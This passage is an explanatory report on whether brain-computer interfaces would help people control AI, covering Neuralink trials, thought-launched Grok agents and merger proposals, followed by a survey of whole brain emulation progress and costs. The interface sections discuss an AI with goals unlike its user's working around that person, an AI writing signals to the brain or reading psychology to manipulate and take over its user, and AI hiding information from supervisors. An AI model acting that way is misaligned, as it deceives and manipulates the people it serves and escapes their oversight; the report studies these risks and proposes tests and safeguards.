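If a faster stream exists, a person would still have to confirm what the software finds. The brain may prepare several words before a person chooses one, and a good enough implant might detect words the person is reading silently or has decided not to say. Jiang argues that such words become the person's own communication only once the person selects and authorizes them. An interface that skipped this step could produce text much faster, but some of it would be text the person never meant to send.

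### Lost signals and damaged tissue

An implant that works well after surgery may not keep working. Within weeks of Neuralink's first human operation in January 2024, some of the implant's threads pulled back from Noland Arbaugh's brain. Popular Science reports that only 10 to 15% of his electrodes still worked, as did about 400 of 1,024 in the second patient. Neuralink changed how its software processed the remaining signals. *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*, on the fan site ElonX, reports that Arbaugh later reached 9.51 bits a second with about 15% of the electrodes active.

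That would be about 150 electrodes, not many more than on the arrays university teams had used for years. If the report is right, better software and practice improved his cursor control more than the other 870 electrodes could have. Neuralink says it corrected the problem in later operations and that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants. It is also working on ways to hold the threads in place.

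BrainGate, a university research programme, has longer records. Hahn and colleagues (2025) studied how many electrodes kept detecting neurons in 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2019, and mention encouraging safety results from the same group. Rubin and colleagues published those results in 2023, reporting 68 device-related adverse events, six of them serious. The most common problem was irritated skin around the connector that passed through the scalp. None of the 14 had an infection inside the skull or died because of the device. Fully implanted devices avoid the connector, but surgeons still have to open the skull, which risks bleeding and infection.

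Neuralink said in January 2026 that it had recorded no serious device-related adverse events among its 21 participants. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If the true risk were 13% per person, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no such events. A paralysed person who cannot speak might reasonably accept a risk of that size, but it is hard to see why an office worker would.

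Electrodes also damage the tissue they enter. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen (2024) writes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, which he calls "the butcher number". He concludes that the method can't safely grow to millions of connections. If each of a million electrodes killed ten neurons, the brain would lose only ten million of its roughly 86 billion, but the deaths would be concentrated in the areas the device was meant to help. The electrodes could also injure blood vessels that supply many more cells.

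### From a thousand electrodes to a million

Benson-Tilsen guesses that a device would need more than a million connections to greatly improve a person's ability to solve problems. Current implants have fewer than ten thousand. Ten doublings from 1,024 electrodes would give 1,048,576, so the time needed to reach a million depends almost entirely on how long each doubling takes.

Stevenson and Kording estimated in 2011 that the number of neurons scientists could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. The number of electrodes in human implants has grown at a similar rate. BrainGate began in 2004 with arrays of about 100 electrodes, and Neuralink implanted 1,024 in 2024, which is about 3.4 doublings in 20 years, or one about every six years. Neuralink plans to increase the number to 3,000 but has given no date, so the third row below uses an assumed first implant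 date of January 2028.

| Basis for the estimate | Years per doubling | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons recorded at once, 1950s to 2011 | About 7 | About 70 |
| Electrodes in human implants, 2004 to 2024 | About 6 | About 60 |
| Neuralink's plan, if it succeeds by January 2028 | About 2.6 | About 26 |
| One doubling every year, as an optimistic assumption | 1 | 10 |

The second and third estimates are each based on two devices, so they are very rough. A new method could also bring faster progress than the trend suggests. Ultrasound doesn't need a separate wire for every place it reaches, which is one reason to fund it even though electrodes are far ahead today. But a million electrodes would provide fewer than a million useful connections if 85% of them stopped working, or if they could only read brain activity. Even if the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2026,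 it would not reach a million until 2036, and trials and approval would take more time.

Benson-Tilsen's figure of a million is a guess, and he says he made up the numbers in the essay's summary table. The figure is for an unusual device that would connect distant parts of one brain to each other, adding to its natural wiring, in the hope that neurons would learn to use the new links. He thinks connecting two people's brains might take about a hundredth as many connections, so researchers could try it sooner, but he isn't sure it would make the pair much better at difficult problems.

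He is less hopeful about connecting a brain to a computer, because programmers don't know what the computer should do with the signals to help someone think. When a person tries to move a cursor, engineers know the right output and can train the software on it. Nobody has a comparable example of a signal that would help a person understand a difficult plan, and adding electrodes would not provide one.

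## Whether a neural interface would give people more control

Supporters of neural interfaces say that an interface would send a person's commands faster, help the person understand more, and make the AI part of the person. These claims are easy to confuse, but a device could do any one of these things without the others, and each would have a very different effect on human control.

In 2023, Elon Musk described a long-term goal of increasing the bandwidth between people, or between people and machines, by a factor of 1,000 or more, according to MIT Technology Review's *Elon Musk wants more bandwidth between people and machines* (2023). He has also talked about merging with AI, telling the blogger Tim Urban in 2017 that AI could become a "tertiary layer" of the mind and feel like part of the person.

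Sam Altman's blog post "The Merge", also from 2017, is about survival. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, quotes it in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Altman guessed that people would either be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or work out how to merge with it successfully. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software.)

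Buterin mainly hopes that a fast link would keep a person involved in each decision. The engineer Trent McConaghy, whose slogan is "bci/acc", wants to speed up work on brain-computer interfaces so that people can compete with superintelligence.

### Starting an agent by thinking

On 29 October 2026, Neuralink published an account of three days its engineers spent at the home of a man in its speech trial. He has ALS and can no longer speak or move unaided. Tesla Mag describes the eight prototypes the engineers built with him. With one, he imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running on Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, carries it out by itself on his computer. Neuralink presents this as an early example of what a faster link between brain and machine would allow.

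The speed of the interface matters little once an agent does the work. *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, says that one participant in the speech trial reached 75 words a minute in the first week. At that speed, a ten-word instruction takes 8 seconds. If the agent then works for ten minutes, an interface twice as fast would cut the total time from 608 seconds to 604 and give the user no more control over what the agent did in those ten minutes.

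The agent may still give the man more control over his life, since the alternative could be asking someone else to use the computer for him. There is better evidence of this kind of gain from a user called Casey, whose implant lets him speak through a computer and move a cursor. *Living life through a brain-computer interface* reports that he used it at home almost every day for nearly two years, without a researcher present. He gained independence from other people, which is different from being able to supervise an AI cleverer than he is.

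Another Neuralink prototype detects when the man is trying to speak, so nobody has to press a button to start and stop the speech decoder. That helps a person who is losing the use of his muscles, but the button also made the system less likely to mistake a stray thought for a command. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) notes that Neuralink had tried the new features with only one participant and had not published detailed figures on how accurately the system recognizes commands or how reliable the connection to Grok is. A buyer should ask how often the agent starts by mistake, and whether the user can stop Grok while it is controlling the computer he would use to stop it.

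Some developers also want to remove the need for a deliberate command. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) explains her move to Conduit, a start-up that trains AI models to turn signals from head-worn sensors into text. She imagines a morning in 2027 when software converts every ten seconds of her thoughts into instructions and sends them to a coding agent. When she wonders whether a mathematical technique might be useful after all, a new agent starts working on it. Another agent starts when she briefly thinks about a lunch appointment while making coffee.

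Bashkansky likes this vision because it has a human in the loop. But an eight-hour day contains 2,880 ten-second chunks. If one in ten started a task, checking each of the 288 tasks for two minutes would take 9.6 hours. She would supply the ideas but couldn't check most of what the agents did with them. People also wonder about things they haven't decided to do, and they need to be able to consider a bad idea without starting a task.

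She expects the software to be useful before it is accurate, because a language model can use context to fill the gaps, much as a map helps correct a noisy GPS signal. The more the model fills in, the less of the message comes from the person. This problem has already come up with Bradford Smith, the third person to receive a Neuralink implant. t3n's *Neuralink-Patient enthüllt* reports that Grok suggested things for him to say and drafted some of his posts on X. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* points to the dashes in one reply, which are common in chatbots' writing, and discusses the worry that nobody can distinguish what Smith means from what Grok suggests. Smith could presumably read a draft before posting it, but not if the software sent it automatically.

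### Whether it would help people understand

Understanding more would help people control AI directly, because they could judge a plan before approving it. Ball compares AI to writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and so build longer chains of reasoning. He believes augmenting our brains is probably the only way to keep up with the complexity AI will create. A device might, for example, make someone aware of unnoticed connections between their own ideas.

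niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, lists more specific possibilities. People might hold about 11 items in working memory instead of 7, or send somebody a whole mental model instead of explaining it. They might also follow an AI's reasoning as it happens and notice undesirable thoughts, including attempts to hide information. That last ability would be extremely valuable for supervision if anyone could build it.

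The main objection, made in If Anyone Builds It's *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, is that screens already put information into people's brains, and the visual system is very good at taking in words. To improve on reading, an interface would have to connect new knowledge to a person's existing thoughts, beliefs and skills in just the right way. Scientists are still far from knowing the "data format" the brain uses for these. Keyboards and mice are hard to improve on for similar reasons, at least for people who can use their hands.

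Images may be an exception. The neuroscientist Lee Miller told MIT Technology Review that it was "folly" to think wires between two people would work better than talking. But other scientists conceded that a direct link might be quicker for someone who can clearly picture a mugger's face but needs a long time to describe it to a sketch artist. The volunteer with the river poster could use such a link to show the AI what she had in mind. The link would help people set goals more than it would help them judge a plan the AI had made.

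Whether a neural interface would give people more control depends largely on whether they struggle to receive information or to understand it. niplav expects AI systems to use increasingly alien concepts, which somebody will have to translate into human ones. A faster connection to the brain wouldn't translate them, and if a good translation existed, a screen could display it. Ball himself acknowledges that people may only need a breakthrough in user interface design.

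Even a large improvement in a supervisor's abilities might do little for human control if AI keeps advancing. niplav suspects that an interface would make a supervisor better by some fixed factor. If people became twice as good at supervising, an AI that then became twice as capable would cancel the gain. As an illustration, suppose the difficulty of supervision grew as fast as METR's time horizons, which had been doubling every 89 days. A twofold improvement would last about three months, and a tenfold improvement about ten months.

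*If Anyone Builds It* argues that even if a person could control ten computers at once by thought, an AI might control a million. It adds that even a partial understanding of how the brain stores knowledge could help AI researchers before it helped anyone build a better implant. The site still supports making people smarter, because they might find a way out of the danger, but it does not consider this a substitute for halting AI research.

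niplav became slightly more favourable to the idea after collecting the arguments, and raised the expected value of this research by a factor of about 1.5. Other work, such as learning to interpret what happens inside AI models, still looked better. That comparison is important for a funder, since such work could help people understand an AI's plans without surgery.

### When the AI feels like part of the person

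Musk's claim about merging relies on an analogy with the brain. The limbic system is involved in emotion and appetite, while the cortex does most deliberate thinking. In the passage niplav quotes, Urban explains that a hungry person says "I'm hungry" and doesn't blame their limbic system. Musk expects the AI's answers to feel like the person's own thoughts in the same way, and disagreements with it to feel like an internal debate. Urban at first imagined the AI as a voice in his head, but later decided that it would fully be him.

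niplav objects that the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimizer than the cortex with goals of its own. The two also live or die together, whereas an AI could run without the person or connect to somebody else. If its goals differed from theirs, it would have a reason to work around them, because they might interfere. In a merger with such an AI, the human part would be in the way.

Feeling that the AI is part of you could also make it harder to control. People can question a suggestion partly because they know where it came from. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even though they could see that software was asking for permission. If a suggestion arrived as a hunch, the person couldn't tell that it came from the AI and might have no more reason to doubt it than any other hunch. They could feel completely in charge while the AI made most of their decisions.

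Connecting people to AI doesn't make the two want the same thing, and it wouldn't protect anyone from AI systems that hadn't merged with a person. Altman also doesn't address either problem in the passage that Bashkansky quotes, where he called a merge probably the best case because two species that both want to be dominant will come into conflict.

When niplav looked for a clear account of how merging would make AI safe, none turned up. In one possible version, an AI could present several outcomes and read from a person's brain how desirable each one is. In another, people could do the long-term planning while the AI handled the short-term work. Both are staged systems that people could also take part in through a keyboard, though more slowly. Copying a person's values directly from the brain would be a bigger change, but niplav thinks the brain is unlikely to store its ultimate goals in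 a form an AI could use.

### The link works in both directions

A fast link to an untrustworthy AI also gives that AI a way to influence the person. People have long experience with manipulation through speech and text, but none with hostile signals sent directly to their neurons, so niplav thinks an AI that could write to the brain would have a better chance of taking over its user. Restricting the device to a few signals in one brain region would make it less useful and might not contain the effects, because the brain isn't neatly divided into separate modules.

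A device that only reads from the brain avoids this problem. But the AI could still use the signals to learn about the user's psychology, and then manipulate the user through what it shows on a screen.

People, as well as the AI, could attack a neural interface. In 2017, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers because someone nearby with the right equipment could have changed the pacing or drained the battery. The FDA knew of no patient harmed this way. An attacker would have more to gain from a neural interface that can start an agent, since the agent may have access to the user's messages and money.

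| What the device can do | How someone could misuse it | What would limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Read brain signals | Learn what the person tries to say or how they react, and exploit it | Processing on the device, with recordings deleted afterwards |
| Write brain signals | Change what the person feels or notices | Fixed hardware limits on stimulation, and a log that the person's doctor can read |
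| Start an agent | Give orders in the person's name | Separate confirmation for payments, deletions and messages |
| Accept software updates | Change how the device behaves without the person noticing | The right to refuse an update or go back to the old version |

Most of these safeguards make the device less convenient, and some would slow its development. Neuralink's participants have used their implants for more than 50,000 hours, according to *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* (2026), another iXBT report. The company used the recordings to train a general model of brain signals, which it says has cut some participants' calibration from ten minutes a day to ten minutes a week. It plans to combine data from different participants and to offer outside developers an interface for working with the motor cortex. Participants benefit from the shorter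 calibration, but Neuralink couldn't have trained the model if it had deleted every recording.

Several governments have started to regulate brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information from it. In 2024, Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their consumer privacy laws. Colorado generally requires companies to get consent before processing such data, while California gives people a right to limit some uses of it. Both laws exempt much clinical trial data, so participants depend more on research rules and the consent forms they signed. Ball also asks how warrants and subpoenas should work when a court could demand a record of someone's mental activity, a question that consumer privacy laws don't settle.

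The most relevant law on manipulation is probably the EU's AI Act. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal or purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm, and its introductory text mentions machine-brain interfaces. Enforcement could be difficult, because someone who has been successfully manipulated may see no reason to complain. The US has addressed hacking since 2023 by requiring companies that want to sell internet-connected medical devices to give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing security flaws. This rule might not cover a headband sold for controlling a laptop, because the headband might not count as a medical device.

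None of these laws guarantees that a manufacturer will still exist in ten years. Patients whose eye implants lasted longer than their manufacturers could not simply buy a replacement. Ball has a different worry about dependence, that people might be unable to opt out. If workers with interfaces get much more done, their colleagues may have to choose between wearing one and losing their jobs, even if they are legally free to refuse.

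### Nielsen's objection and the open-source reply

Because of these dangers, Buterin wants a security-focused open-source movement to take a leading role instead of closed companies and venture capital funds. Anyone may read, change and share open-source code, so users of an open interface could in principle find out what it does with their brain signals and change anything they disliked.

In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (2023), Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, doubts that this is enough. He argues that technology moves control over humanity to the people who make the tools, even when the tools are open source. Only a tiny fraction of people have the skill to modify such software, and fewer have the time and money. His own browser is open source, but in practice he has to use it as it comes. He thinks the problem will get worse as technology becomes a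 larger part of people's lives, and a device in the brain would be a very large part.

Nielsen considers the reply that a superintelligent AI could do the modifying, so a person who disliked their browser would tell the AI to rewrite it. He thinks this would give people back some control, but not much, because saying exactly what you want is a rare skill, as any film director knows. People would also have to trust the AI to rewrite software connected to their brains, when the interface was meant to keep that AI under control.

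Nielsen is right that open code doesn't put most users in charge of their tools. But users can benefit from it without reading the code themselves. Independent experts can look for hidden data collection, and another company can take over the software if the first one fails. Users still have to trust somebody, but they can choose whom. To take over an implant's software, the new company would need the published code and also the hardware specifications, the keys to install its own software and the decoder trained on that user's brain.

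Paying for this is harder. Nielsen points out that markets tend to supply too little safety and security because the companies that provide them get only a small part of the benefit. He thinks Buterin doesn't explain how to change that. A funder could pay for independent security audits, or give grants only to companies that arrange for someone else to maintain their devices if they go out of business.

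Buterin's broader reply is that independent superintelligence would make all these problems worse. This supports neural interfaces only if they and independent superintelligence are the only options. Someone who can manage with a good screen and an undo button avoids most of the risks in the table.

### What a real gain would look like

The most useful test is whether people catch more of an AI agent's errors with the interface than with a screen. Testers could give each user a series of the agent's plans, some with planted errors, and randomly assign each plan to be reviewed through the interface or on the screen. Users should have equal time for both, and testers should also count how many sound plans users reject. The screen has to be well designed, with changes marked and explanations beside them, or the interface may do better only because it was designed more carefully.

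The test also has to be large enough. If users caught 15 of 20 errors with the interface and 12 of 20 with the screen, the difference could easily be luck. Catching 75 of 100 compared with 60 of 100 would be fairly convincing, as long as the difference didn't come entirely from a few users. For paralysed people, the interface needs a separate comparison with an eye tracker or whatever they would otherwise use.

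Testers could check understanding by turning the interface off and asking the user to explain the plan. Someone who did well only while connected might be repeating what the AI supplied. If the interface helped with understanding, its advantage over the screen should also grow as the plans became harder. If it saved the same few seconds on every plan, it probably only made responses faster.

Devices that write to the brain need a further test. Users could record their goals and make a set of choices, then choose again after sessions of real and sham stimulation, without knowing which was which. If only real stimulation moved their choices towards the AI's recommendations, and they couldn't give a reason for the change, the device would be influencing them in a way they had not agreed to. A good result would be that they rejected bad recommendations at least as often as people using a screen.

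The maker of an interface that starts agents could publish how many start by mistake in a normal day, how many of those the user notices, and how long it takes to stop one. Testers should try the stop command while the agent is busy and the signal from the brain is poor, then repeat the test with a separate switch that doesn't depend on the implant. The maker could also disconnect its servers for a week to test whether users can manage without them.

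## What it takes to upload a human brain, and how far the work has got

Uploading requires a computer to take over the brain's work, which takes much more than a fast connection to the brain. Nobody has yet produced a convincing emulation of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons. But researchers have improved nearly every part of the process since 2008, and some now think a human emulation is possible within decades.

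### The diary and the person who wrote it

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) uses a diary to explain how a simulation differs from an emulation. A language model trained on a person's diary could convincingly copy their style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make something up. A true emulation of the person's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there wasn't one.

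The language model is a simulation because it matches what the person wrote without reproducing what made them write it. A diary isn't enough to identify those causes, since many different brains could have produced the same pages. Adding a lifetime of emails and videos would improve the imitation but probably still wouldn't identify them. A buyer could test a supposed upload by asking about things the person knew but never recorded.

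A project's label doesn't show which kind of model it will produce. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and notes doubts about the plan's usefulness and feasibility. A trained model could predict brain activity very well and still be a simulation.

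### From a living brain to a running model

The work starts with recording the living brain, because dead tissue doesn't show how its neurons behaved. Electrodes detect each pulse a neuron fires, but usually from no more than a few thousand neurons. Researchers can also genetically alter neurons to glow when active and film them through a microscope. This has captured about a million neurons at once in mice, though often at only 1 to 30 pictures a second, which is too slow to show every pulse. Ethical and technical limits restrict the genetic method in people, so human recordings usually cover only hundreds of neurons.

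The next stage destroys the brain. After death, technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals and cut it into sections, often just tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 forum post, argues that scanning a living brain in enough detail faces fundamental physical barriers. If the team later found that it had failed to record something important, such as a protein, it could not scan the same brain again.

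Electron microscopes then photograph the sections. The gaps between connected neurons are 20 to 30 nanometres wide, so each pixel has to cover about 10 to 20 nanometres. Maximilian Schons, who led the 2025 report, cites a Wellcome Trust estimate that 20 microscopes running day and night would take five years to image one mouse brain (Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

Software aligns the pictures and traces each neuron from one section to the next. It sometimes splits a neuron or merges two, so people have to proofread the result. The finished map of neurons and their connections is called a connectome. Proofreading the first complete map of an adult fly's brain took 33 person-years, or roughly half an hour for each of its 140,000 neurons.

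Electron microscopes show the shape of a connection but very little of its chemistry. Two receptor proteins that respond differently to the same signal can look identical. Researchers can stain tissue to reveal particular proteins, but as of October 2025 nobody had made a connectome with this kind of labelling.

Programmers then describe each neuron with equations. These contain adjustable numbers, called parameters, for things such as the strength of each input and the neuron's recovery time after firing. A detailed model of one neuron can easily have 50,000 parameters. The programmers adjust them until the model's activity matches the recordings, but the recordings are usually too limited to determine them all. Very different settings may fit the recordings equally well but make the model behave differently in a new situation.

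The model also needs a simulated or robotic body, because a brain's activity depends on input from its senses. Finally, researchers compare the model with the original animal. They can check whether the model predicts recordings they held back, or switch off the same neurons in both and compare the effects. They can also test whether anyone can tell the model's behaviour from the animal's, and Schons says every current model fails this test.

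There is no scientific consensus on how closely an upload must match the original to be "good enough", according to Brown, a researcher whose views appear on a page from MIT's McGovern Institute. The team making an upload would have to test the person's memory and character thoroughly before the scan, because the original brain would be gone afterwards.

### Progress from worms to humans

The table draws mainly on work by Zanichelli, Schons and their colleagues. The recording column gives the largest share of neurons that researchers have recorded at once, even if only briefly.

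| Species | Neurons | Share recorded | Wiring map | What models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 50% | About ten complete maps | Crawl towards simulated chemicals |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | About 80% | Whole brain imaged, with proofreading unfinished in 2025 | Swim in response to what they see |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | About 1% | Complete maps of a female brain and a male nervous system | Reproduce parts of feeding and grooming |
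| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Imitate activity in parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the brain | Run simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Sceptics often cite the worm *C. elegans*, because scientists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. A recent model, BAAIWorm, reproduces the worm's zigzag crawl, but the model's connections are fixed and it cannot learn. In the 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons attributes this to missing data. Worms twist so much as they crawl that researchers have recorded less than a third of their neurons during free movement. This explanation is fair, but it also implies that a complete wiring diagram of a human brain would be far from enough to upload it.

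The zebrafish larva may soon provide better evidence. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in one larva during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same animal's brain. With both kinds of data from one animal, they can test whether its wiring explains its activity. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the team expected to finish the wiring map in 2026.

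Simulations of mammal brains have become large by relying on averages and guesses. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a simulation of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team built it from databases of cell types and connectivity because nobody has a complete wiring map of a mouse's cortex. The simulation shows that a supercomputer can run a model of this size, but it is not a copy of any particular mouse's cortex.

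The largest model of a human brain has the same weakness. In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that also run most AI. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan of one of the researchers and gave each neuron about 600 connections, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. The model took about ten hours to simulate five minutes of brain activity. At that speed, the 25 seconds of thought needed for each check in the 100-step example would take about 50 minutes.

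### Why nobody has uploaded a fly

The best-known fly model, published by Shiu and colleagues in *Nature* in 2024, covers more than 127,000 neurons. It uses the real wiring map but is otherwise simple. Every neuron has the same electrical properties. The strength of each link depends on the number of connections between the two neurons, whether they excite or inhibit, and a single multiplier that the team set by trial and error.

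When the team activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the model and triggered the feeding response. The model also reproduced part of grooming, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that a fly's wiring determines some of its behaviour. But Schons points out that most of the virtual brain was inactive during the feeding test, and the model didn't fly, learn or court a mate.

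In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems claimed to have connected a complete emulation of a fly's brain to a virtual body, producing several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the model had more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Eon had published code for the emulated brain, which was based on Shiu and colleagues' model. It had not published code for the link to the body, which was the new part, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the movement came from the fly's wiring and how much from the software controlling the body.

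Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Infobae's *De ratones a moscas de la fruta* (2026) announced the first complete digital transfer of a living creature's brain wiring, but put its neuron count at about 4,000, roughly a thirtieth of Eon's figure.

More publicity followed in September, when Januszewski and Jain (2026), in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience*, presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. Researchers had released a version of it in late 2025. The map covers about 166,700 neurons and, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*, more than 300 million connections. Unlike the earlier map of a female brain, it includes the nerve cord, which carries signals between the brain and the body, so programmers can more easily use it to control a virtual fly.

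People soon posted videos of the fly's brain apparently playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026), the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". The creator of the *Beat Saber* demonstration trained it on one song, and it failed on others because it made little use of what the fly could see. Other projects added a flexible, trainable program on top of the fly's wiring, but such a program could learn the game without the wiring.

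Mineault explains that a connectome gives the number of connections between neurons but leaves out their exact strength, their delays and the electrical properties of each cell. He considers a complete loop from sensation to movement through an intact connectome an unsolved problem. That is a reason to doubt Eon's claim until outsiders can examine the link to the body. A useful check would be to scramble the wiring and retrain the system. If the scrambled fly played equally well, the real wiring would not explain its success.

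### What a human connectome would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that mapping a neuron, from preparing the tissue to proofreading, cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and $100 in recent larval zebrafish projects. Multiplying the cost per neuron by the number of neurons in a larger brain gives a rough cost for mapping it.

| Price per neuron | Mouse (70 million neurons) | Human (86 billion neurons) |
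|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $70 billion | $86 trillion |
| $100 | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| $1 | $70 million | $86 billion |
| $0.10 | $7 million | $8.6 billion |

The $100 row may currently be too low for mammals. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) reports that a mouse's brain has 500 times as many neurons as a fly's but 10,000 times the volume, so each neuron accounts for about 20 times as much tissue. A mouse neuron's branches cross many more sections, and the software can lose track of them at every crossing. Schons says that a complex mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more to proofread, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron. He puts the typical price for rodents at about $1,000.

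Other estimates are lower. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust expected proofreading a mouse brain to cost $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Reviewers of the human sample spent about 3.5 hours on each neuron. They had fully proofread only 104 of its roughly 16,000, so that average may not hold for the rest of the brain.

Better tracing software could reduce the price most directly. Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, checks whether a proposed join looks like part of a real neuron. With it, people could proofread about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, 84 times the rate of about 800 in the Wellcome estimate.

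Expansion microscopy could make imaging cheaper. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells to around 20 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can show the connections. They can also stain the swollen tissue to identify proteins, which would supply some of the missing chemical information. The method also creates problems of scale, since a human brain expanded 24 times in each direction would fill about 18 cubic metres and weigh around 19 tonnes.

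The non-profit E11 Bio wants to avoid most proofreading by giving each neuron a random combination of 20 proteins. The combination works as a barcode, so software can recognize pieces of the same neuron without following it through every section. But the neurons have to make the proteins themselves, so researchers have to genetically alter them while they are alive, which is much easier to do in a mouse than in a person.

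Schons expects the first mouse connectome to cost at most a few hundred million dollars if software does nearly all the proofreading. Scaling this up a thousandfold gives about $100 billion for the first human connectome, or a little over $1 per neuron, and tens of billions for each one after that. His optimistic budget for the first human emulation is also only tens of billions, even though an emulation needs far more than a connectome, so he must expect prices to fall further.

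The price fell about 165-fold between 1986 and 2025, halving roughly every five years. At that pace, it would take until the late 2070s to fall another thousandfold, from $100 to 10 cents. The comparison is crude because it mixes species. Most of the improvement also came after 2010, so the recent pace has been faster than the average.

### Storing and running it

Imaging a mouse brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would produce about one exabyte (a billion gigabytes) of data. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human brain would produce 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than 2,000 times as much. The world's total storage capacity in 2025 was somewhere between tens and hundreds of zettabytes.

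Recent compression methods could shrink the raw image data by a factor of up to 128. The finished wiring map would take up only a few petabytes, or a few millionths of the raw data. A project could save space by deleting the images after tracing the neurons, but it couldn't then go back to them if it had missed something.

Running the model is less daunting. Schons estimates that the simplest kind of model would need about 20 GPUs for a mouse and 20,000 for a human. His essay puts the computing power needed for the mouse model at 5 to 10 petaflops (a petaflop is a million billion calculations a second), while the 2025 report puts it at about 0.1. The disagreement matters less than it seems because the main difficulty is holding the data in memory and moving it between chips quickly enough.

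*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a more detailed model would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to run one person at normal speed. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip per hour, that would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. The author used an AI model for many of the calculations, so the figures are rough, but they suggest that the first uploads would be very expensive workers. An upload that thinks 1,000 times faster, like the one in the 100-step example, would have to come later.

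### What the wiring doesn't show

Even a perfect connectome might not reveal what a brain does. In 2023, Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how others responded, for 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals that act beyond their direct connections. Evidence from mice is more encouraging. Holler and colleagues found in 2021 that the size of a connection between neurons predicts its strength.

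Schons hopes that AI could learn to infer neurons' activity from their structure, much as speech software turns sound into text. It would train on brain tissue whose activity researchers had recorded and whose wiring they had mapped. One speech model learned from 680,000 hours of audio, whereas the first such sample from a mammal covered one cubic millimetre and cost $100 million. He calls the idea speculative, but a human emulation would probably depend on something like it. On current trends, recording a whole mouse brain is decades away, and recording a whole human brain could take centuries or prove impossible.

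Success with a fly would also be limited evidence that the method works for people. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that wiring drives much of a fly's behavior, while learning matters more in the mammalian cortex. The details that distinguish one person from another may therefore be the hardest to infer from other people's brains.

Learning is a large gap, because most current models keep connection strengths fixed. Such an emulation might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. To learn as a person does, it would need the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. These changes depend on gene activity, hormones, sleep and stress. Researchers can't watch them throughout a brain, because the scans that show enough detail destroy the tissue.

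Mistakes in these rules might be hard to notice at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* compares the likely effect to that of long-term drug use, which can leave someone recognizable but change their emotions, learning and personality. The post suggests that a million laboratory measurements of how neurons change would cost about $100 million, and a hundred million measurements would cost $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements would be needed.

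The brain also contains glial cells, which aren't neurons but help keep them alive and can affect the connections between them. Researchers know little about how much glial cells contribute to thought. Existing scans show these cells, so a team could map them if necessary. Hormones are harder to include because their levels change, and a scan of dead tissue captures only one moment.

### Forecasts since 2008

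In the first detailed roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that emulating a human brain should be possible before mid-century if modelling the electrical behaviour of neurons is enough. They expected emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier.

The "50 percent by 2064" estimate comes from Sandberg (2014), *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*. He generated 100,000 scenarios by combining guesses about progress in computing, scanning and neuroscience. Among the scenarios where emulation arrived, it came by 2053 in a quarter, by 2064 in half and by 2080 in three quarters.

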